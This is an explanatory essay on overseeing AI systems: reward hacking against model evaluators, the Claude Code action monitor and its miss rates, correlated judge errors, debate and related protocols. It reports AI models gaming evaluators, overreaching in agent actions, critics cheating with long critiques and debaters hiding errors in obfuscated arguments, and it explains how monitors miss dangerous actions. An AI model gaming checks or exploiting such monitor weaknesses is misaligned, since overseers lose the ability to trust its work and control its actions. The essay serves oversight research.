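The same evaluator can also miss more errors when it judges a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi report on a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Testing an evaluator on older models' answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will judge newer models.

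### Slowing the decline

Developers can stop training before quality falls if they can tell when that will happen. They can't rely on the training evaluator's own score, which usually keeps rising even as quality falls. Yang and colleagues checked quality every 20 steps with a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per word it read and was too expensive to use on every answer. Using a stronger judge throughout, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in half of their main runs, works better but costs more.

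Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the trained model write answers while it was shown the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores. Developers can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to get better answers than the model has already produced.

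Another remedy is to make the evaluator less predictable. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion was not always rewarded. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, however, and in science the largest model fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without the remedy.

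Developers can also retrain reward models on new human feedback as the system changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. People therefore have to keep providing feedback after the evaluator is first trained.

None of these methods can add a consideration that the rubric lacks. If no criterion covers the traveller's family, a judge that applies the rubric better will still not notice the missed birthday dinner. In another test by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

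### Two stages of checking in Claude Code

The check in Claude Code judges actions while the system is in use, so it must be fast as well as accurate. Anthropic divides it into two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action goes ahead unless the model would block it, in which case the model reconsiders the case, this time reasoning about it before deciding. Most actions need only the quick answer, so the slower reasoning adds little to the total computation.

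The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic withheld the explanations to keep the agent from talking the check into a bad decision. In tests, the check also judged overreaching actions less accurately when it could read the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions.

The full check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which the agent had really overreached. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%. The table applies these rates to an imaginary day of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous.

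| | First stage alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,990 harmless actions | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The second stage removes about 809 false alarms a day and lets through one more dangerous action. It is worth having unless a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually means the agent has to try once more, so the second stage seems worthwhile for everyday coding but not for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

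A company could instead have a person review everything the first stage flags. At eight seconds each, the 858 flagged actions would take just under two hours. But the reviewer would have to catch 89% of the dangerous actions to match the second stage, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

The table's false alarm rates and miss rates come from different test sets. Anthropic measured the false alarm rates on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the miss rates on 52 actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set of 52 also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may miss those more often.

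The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably a little too low, because Anthropic tuned that stage on the same 52 actions. A fairer test uses cases the developers have never seen. Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, create attacks on the check and keep some secret. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were artificial, so the 7% does not replace the 17%.

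In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Better knowledge of computers would not fix this, because the check lacks information about what the user wants. The user could supply that information by answering one question, but the check would have to detect when a question is needed.

### Whether the problem has only moved

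One objection is that someone now has to oversee the evaluator. A company might add a second evaluator to check the first. If each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their errors were independent, both would miss the same action only 2.9% of the time. But models trained in similar ways on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

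$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. More judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine model judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

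With the same correlation between errors, a second check in Claude Code would reduce the misses from 17% to 8.4%, rather than to the 2.9% expected if the errors were independent. That would still be a useful improvement, though the correlation comes from a very different task. Human annotators also share errors. By Kohli's measure, they were worth 5.8 votes on the same items, but people disagree on many of those items, and the human majority defined the right answer.

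Earlier research had found that model judges prefer their own writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that they also tend to favour other models that make similar mistakes to theirs. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another developer as 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. The bias remained across all nine judges after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

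They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a company will find it harder to choose an evaluator that does not make the same mistakes as its agent. Claude Code carries this risk because one Claude model checks the actions of another. Anthropic's figures do not show whether a model from a different developer would catch the actions that the Claude evaluator misses.

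Even so, handing judgements to a machine evaluator helps, because people can test one evaluator carefully and then use it on millions of actions, whereas they would have to keep monitoring thousands of human reviewers for fatigue. People then audit the evaluator, and the amount of work depends on which judgements they check.

In the imaginary day, a reviewer would need an hour and a half to read the 48 actions that the full check blocked, at two minutes each. The reviewer would find the false alarms but none of the misses, which are among the 9,952 actions that went ahead. A reviewer who read a random sample of 810 of those every day, at 30 seconds each, would spend most of each working day on it and find one missed action a week.

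The auditors would do better to read the roughly 810 actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. If Anthropic's rates hold, these include about one dangerous action a day, or 60% of all the misses. The auditors would find about seven times as many dangerous actions in the same hours, provided they could recognise one when only one in 780 actions was dangerous. The first stage did not flag the remaining misses, so this audit would not catch them. Finding them would still require random checks, like those in Christiano's counterfactual scheme, or planted errors.

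Human judgements also remain necessary for measuring how good a model is. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels needed. A company therefore cannot leave most of the work of evaluating its strongest model to a judge of the same strength.

More careful auditing does not help if the auditors cannot recognise a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors.

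## Tests of methods that help people judge hard questions

Auditors who miss half the critical errors in a summary even with unlimited time need help with the judging itself, since more hours will not improve their results much. Researchers have proposed several ways to help while leaving the final decision to a person. Most start from a question that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raised in 2016, which is how a system can learn to respect goals that people can practically check only rarely during training.

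In that form, the problem is how many judgements people must make and how long each one takes. The survey suggested giving an office-cleaning robot rough information about many runs at once, such as a monthly count of complaints from office workers, in addition to having its user inspect a few runs carefully. It also suggested a hierarchy in which a top-level system makes a few large decisions, such as which room to clean next, and trains lower-level systems to carry them out. A person would then have to judge only the large decisions.

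Asking people for fewer judgements doesn't help if they would get those judgements wrong. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists as a separate challenge from cost that people find some work hard to evaluate, such as complex code, weather forecasts and summaries of whole books.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a method called amplification in 2018. It works in a cycle:

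1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer in one go.
5. The person starts again with the improved model and a harder question.

The fourth step keeps the number of human decisions from multiplying at every level, as it would if each adviser had to consult people. Amplification mainly reduces the time each judgement takes, because small questions are quick to answer. It may also let people correctly answer questions they would have got wrong without splitting them up. It reduces the number of judgements only if the model also learns to split the questions.

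In the 2018 experiments, a program stood in for the person, and the questions were small computing problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems. These problems are favourable cases because computer scientists already know how to split them into smaller ones.

OpenAI tested a version with real people in 2021. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel before judging its summary, but only two and a half minutes to read a 600-word passage. The finished summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books. One difficulty is that a detail can look unimportant in its own passage but matter 300 pages later, by which time the summary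 has dropped it. Similarly, a travel assistant that asked separately about the fare, the hotel and the arrival time could miss the birthday dinner.

Errors are also hard to find in a large tree of questions. If each question splits into ten, four rounds of splitting produce 10,000 small questions. Suppose one of them has a wrong answer that spoils the final result. Checking 100 of them at random would take a person more than three hours and give a 1% chance of finding the error.

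### Assistants that help with the evaluation

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained AI systems help a person evaluate another system's work. In their example, a user wants to train an AI system to design computer chips but can't tell a good design from a bad one. The user first trains simpler systems to estimate a chip's speed, heat output, lifetime and security weaknesses, and rates their work. The user can then use those estimates to rate the designs. The method is recursive because systems trained this way can help evaluate even harder work.

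The helpers reduce the time each design takes and make a correct rating more likely, but training them requires additional human judgements. If each helper needed 2,000 comparisons, roughly the minimum that Gao and colleagues found for a reward model, and each comparison took two minutes, four helpers would take 267 hours of human work before the user rated a single chip. The user could spread this work over every later design. The method also depends on evaluation being easier than design at each level. If a helper overlooks a security hole, it passes the mistake on to the level above.

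A simpler kind of help is a written critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in a piece of work and a person checks each one. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT caught more bugs in code than contractors paid to review it.

People working with CriticGPT raised fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone, but they did not catch more real ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people and CriticGPT together did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

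*FactReview* (2026) describes a newer tool that extracts the claims in a scientific paper and checks them against evidence, sometimes by running the paper's code. The model calls cost only $3.20 per paper. Ten postgraduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers, three students to a paper. Working alone, the students found an average of 68.3% of the claims on a list that combined their own and the tool's, while the tool found 88.1%. The list leaves out anything that both the students and the tool overlooked, so these two percentages may be too high. When the tool reported findings that were missing from the students' own reports, the students checked the manuscript and the evidence and accepted 84.6% of the tool's judgements. People therefore often seem able to confirm a problem they did not find.

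### Which help makes people more accurate

A critique can also mislead its reader. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by having people rate 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web for evidence, judged each sentence up to 50 times and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of its judgments that matched that verdict.

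| Who rated the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was unsure about only 280 sentences. It got 60.5% of those right, while the majority answer from people was right on 71.3%. Passing these sentences to people was therefore worthwhile, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall.

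It also saved a great deal of work. The raters gave about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. At that rate, rating every sentence took about 420 hours, and rating only the 280 uncertain ones would take about 61. The method reduced both the number of judgements and the share that were wrong, which few methods do.

When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as the raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made their judgments worse. A company that tested its review tool on new employees could therefore misjudge its effect on experienced ones.

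The approach also relies on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. It got about 125 of the remaining 1,638 sentences wrong (about 8%), and no person saw those errors.

### One receipt out of a thousand

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which a second AI system looks for the first one's errors. The two systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which one won, and developers train both to win. A system cannot simply list objections, because its opponent can answer them. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

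Suppose a company asks how much it spent on 1,024 business trips last year. One system, Alice, answers €512,000, and another, Bob, says this is wrong. The judge could add up the receipts, but at ten seconds each that would take almost three hours. They can settle it faster:

1. Alice states the running total after trip 512, which she says was €250,000.
2. Bob accepts this figure, so the mistake must be in the second half. If he had rejected it, they would have continued with the first half.
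3. Alice states the total at the middle of the disputed half, and Bob again chooses where to continue.
4. After ten rounds, only trip 613 is left. Alice says it raised the total from €301,200 to €301,950.
5. The judge opens that receipt, sees €570 instead of €750, and rules for Bob.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute between two systems over a large pull request. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value. The system that wrote the code goes through the function line by line, and the dispute narrows to one call to a software library. It cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

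Debate reduces the time each judgement takes and can let people correctly judge tasks they could not do themselves. It also requires fewer judgements than amplification, because an opponent with a reason to find the worst step replaces the random checks. However, it depends on the opponent finding the error. If both debaters share a blind spot, as models with similar training often do, neither will point out the error to the judge.

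### How many questions the judge has to answer

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on a branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can verify the work of a powerful one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of *s* simple steps, the judge needs at most

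$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits, meaning yes-or-no pieces of information. For a million steps this is about 23. Twenty of them tell the judge which step Bob means, and the other three are the step's two inputs and the result Alice gave for it. A billion steps would require about 33. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

A debate is of little use if an honest debater needs vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The method is meant for tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but no expert can read every draft a model writes in training. If people always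 give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the contract is.

The 2023 paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to her estimate. The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can affect the final result, but it still does not depend on the length of the review.

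Even a constant number of human ratings can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, settling a dispute takes about 20 million ratings, because the raters' average has to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. At one minute per rating, that is about 160 years of forty-hour weeks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number of ratings grows, not designing a rating service, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A practical version would accept a rougher estimate. A hundred raters could measure a 75% agreement rate to within about nine points, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

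People make these judgements during training. Once the system is in use, the 2023 protocol involves no human judge, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. The theory offers a way to train a system with few human judgements, but a company would still have to decide separately whether a person should approve what the system does.

The protocol also requires debaters who can predict human answers accurately and an argument that people could check in full given enough time. It has no guarantee for questions that people consistently get wrong, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly, and users must supply both rates. In the travel example, a judge who misreads one receipt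 in ten will decide about one such dispute in ten wrongly, however many receipts the debate saves the judge from reading.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Alice can also lie by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone. Suppose she claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the claim is false. Alice nevertheless divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to show which. Much of the world's encryption relies on this being practically impossible. He therefore has to guess, and Alice can divide the range he picks into ten more.

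Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. For the ten ranges, he might say 90% each. Alice has to pick one and show that his estimate is too high or too low, but she cannot locate the factor either, so on average she gains almost nothing. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice to make estimates that she cannot improve on.

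Some true arguments lose as well. If a conclusion requires 100 separate claims to be true, a 1% doubt about each could make the conclusion completely uncertain. Bob can defeat such an argument with small doubts that Alice cannot disprove. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cause only limited changes in the probability of the conclusion:

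$$P(\text{conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each part has at most a probability ε of changing. A chain of 100 necessary claims has a ρ of 100. By contrast, if two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. Evidence of this kind is common in medicine and law, but software can fail because of one wrong line. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests that her case does not rest on any single one.

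Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice is guaranteed only a small reward. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, her guaranteed average is 1/4⁶, or about 1/4,100, of what is at stake in the last round. Developers might have trouble detecting such a small advantage in training.

Three of the co-authors found that an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

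### Debates in front of human judges

In the early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Debates of one or two turns did not help the judges in 2022. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people hold longer debates, in which they could prove their points with quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges made many of their errors in consultancies because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

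Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, up from 60% without help, and weaker AI judges answered 76% correctly, up from 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, but found that debate consistently beat having the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

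Anyone could answer most of the questions after reading the story, so judges who have not read it lack time rather than ability. These results are therefore good evidence that debate reduces how much judges need to read, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions people could not answer by themselves.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate between AI models that had no secret information. They recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the safety of mirror life, which would be organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three turns of up to 100 words each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for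 a false one. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

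The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Debate improved people's accuracy but did not make them reliable. The single-judge figures are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and with so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from the low starting point. People who read something confusing and then guessed again would move from 41% towards 50% without learning anything. The consultancy group began at 51%, so guessing again would not be expected to raise its score.

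Voting did better but takes more people. A 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes to read, so three voters would spend seven and a half minutes in total on one question. Discussion doesn't seem to have helped. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate scored 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterward.

The judges' confidence was more useful. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 gave 75.0% accuracy but kept only 27.6% of the answers. A company could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but about a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

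Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI judges did not work reliably. When not prompted about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. None of the small open models improved significantly, and one dropped from 72% to below 50%.

### Debaters that learn what the judge likes

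Carro and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training matters because a system that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as with reward models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve competition mathematics problems from a weaker model's verdicts. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a copy of the model being trained also wrote a critique, and it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

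Without the critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training on correct answers. That gain is small, but the later stability may matter more, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

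The critics also cheated at first, by writing longer and longer critiques. The judge sided with them on nearly every problem, whether they were right or wrong, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. A person could read a critique that long in under 40 seconds, but it may be too short to explain an objection to a long proof. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy rose, but critics won with objections that had no substance.

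The judge in these experiments was always a model. Human judges might be better at resisting long-winded critiques, or they might have other weaknesses, such as a liking for confident language. Testing this would be expensive because it would require training models against human judges for thousands of rounds.

### A wider gap between judge and system

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight fails as the system grows stronger than its overseer. Their overseers were all models. They rated ability in Elo points, the scale that chess players use, on which a player who is Δ points weaker has an expected score of

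$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}}.$$

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect to score about 9%.

Nested oversight splits the capability gap between an overseer and a stronger model into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 75% of the time and their failures are independent, both succeed about 56% of the time.

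With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% when the overseer had to find a planted weakness in code, and 9.4% in a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate did best but that every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger.

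These percentages depend on the rules of the games, so they don't measure the chance of controlling a real system. They suggest that a method needs retesting with each new generation of models. Carro and colleagues' human judges evaluated arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. People may do better or worse with debaters a year newer, which can find more errors but can also argue better for a falsehood.

### Questions without a known answer

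All of these accuracy figures come from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment used a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI system on questions that experts can answer. Researchers then use the experts' answers to check whether the help worked. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. But often no expert already knows what the consequences of an AI's plans will be. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks where debate is needed most.

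Some benefits of debate should carry over. When the travel assistant describes the evening train and leaves out the birthday dinner, an opponent that knows about the dinner has a strong incentive to mention it. This is better than relying on the traveller to notice the omission. It works because the traveller can confirm the omitted fact.

Forecasts are harder to judge because there is no record to check them against. Suppose two systems disagree about whether a new rail line will revive a town within 20 years. They can narrow the dispute to an assumption about house prices, but the judge still has to estimate a probability. The prover-estimator protocol would score both debaters by that estimate even if it were wrong. Developers could instead score the forecasts by what happens, but 20 years is too long to wait during a training run.

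Value judgements raise a different difficulty. Once the traveller knows about the dinner, they may be the only person who can judge whether it matters more than arriving rested. The rail line affects thousands of people, and they disagree about it. Stochastic debate treats disagreement as a percentage to predict, so it can establish that 60% of raters prefer the line, but not whether the other 40% should have to accept it, which is a political question.

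In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure judgement on an open-ended question: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better? They had a model write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

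The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. Almost all the other models scored within the range that chance would explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely they answer it.

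A company therefore could not yet safely replace experts with a model for this kind of judgement. But the 77% applies to pairs chosen because experts felt strongly about them, and experts agreed much less on a typical pair. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and said that the models also had little chance to think or search the web. Both might have chosen differently with more time.

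Models seem to do much better where the results of research can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model or expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score, and its average cost per run was about a thirtieth as high. This does not contradict TASTE, because choosing experiments with quick results is a different skill from choosing a research direction. The two tests also define success differently, since TasteVal scores what the research achieved and TASTE scores agreement with experts, who may have preferred the worse proposal. Checking whether they did would require carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results.
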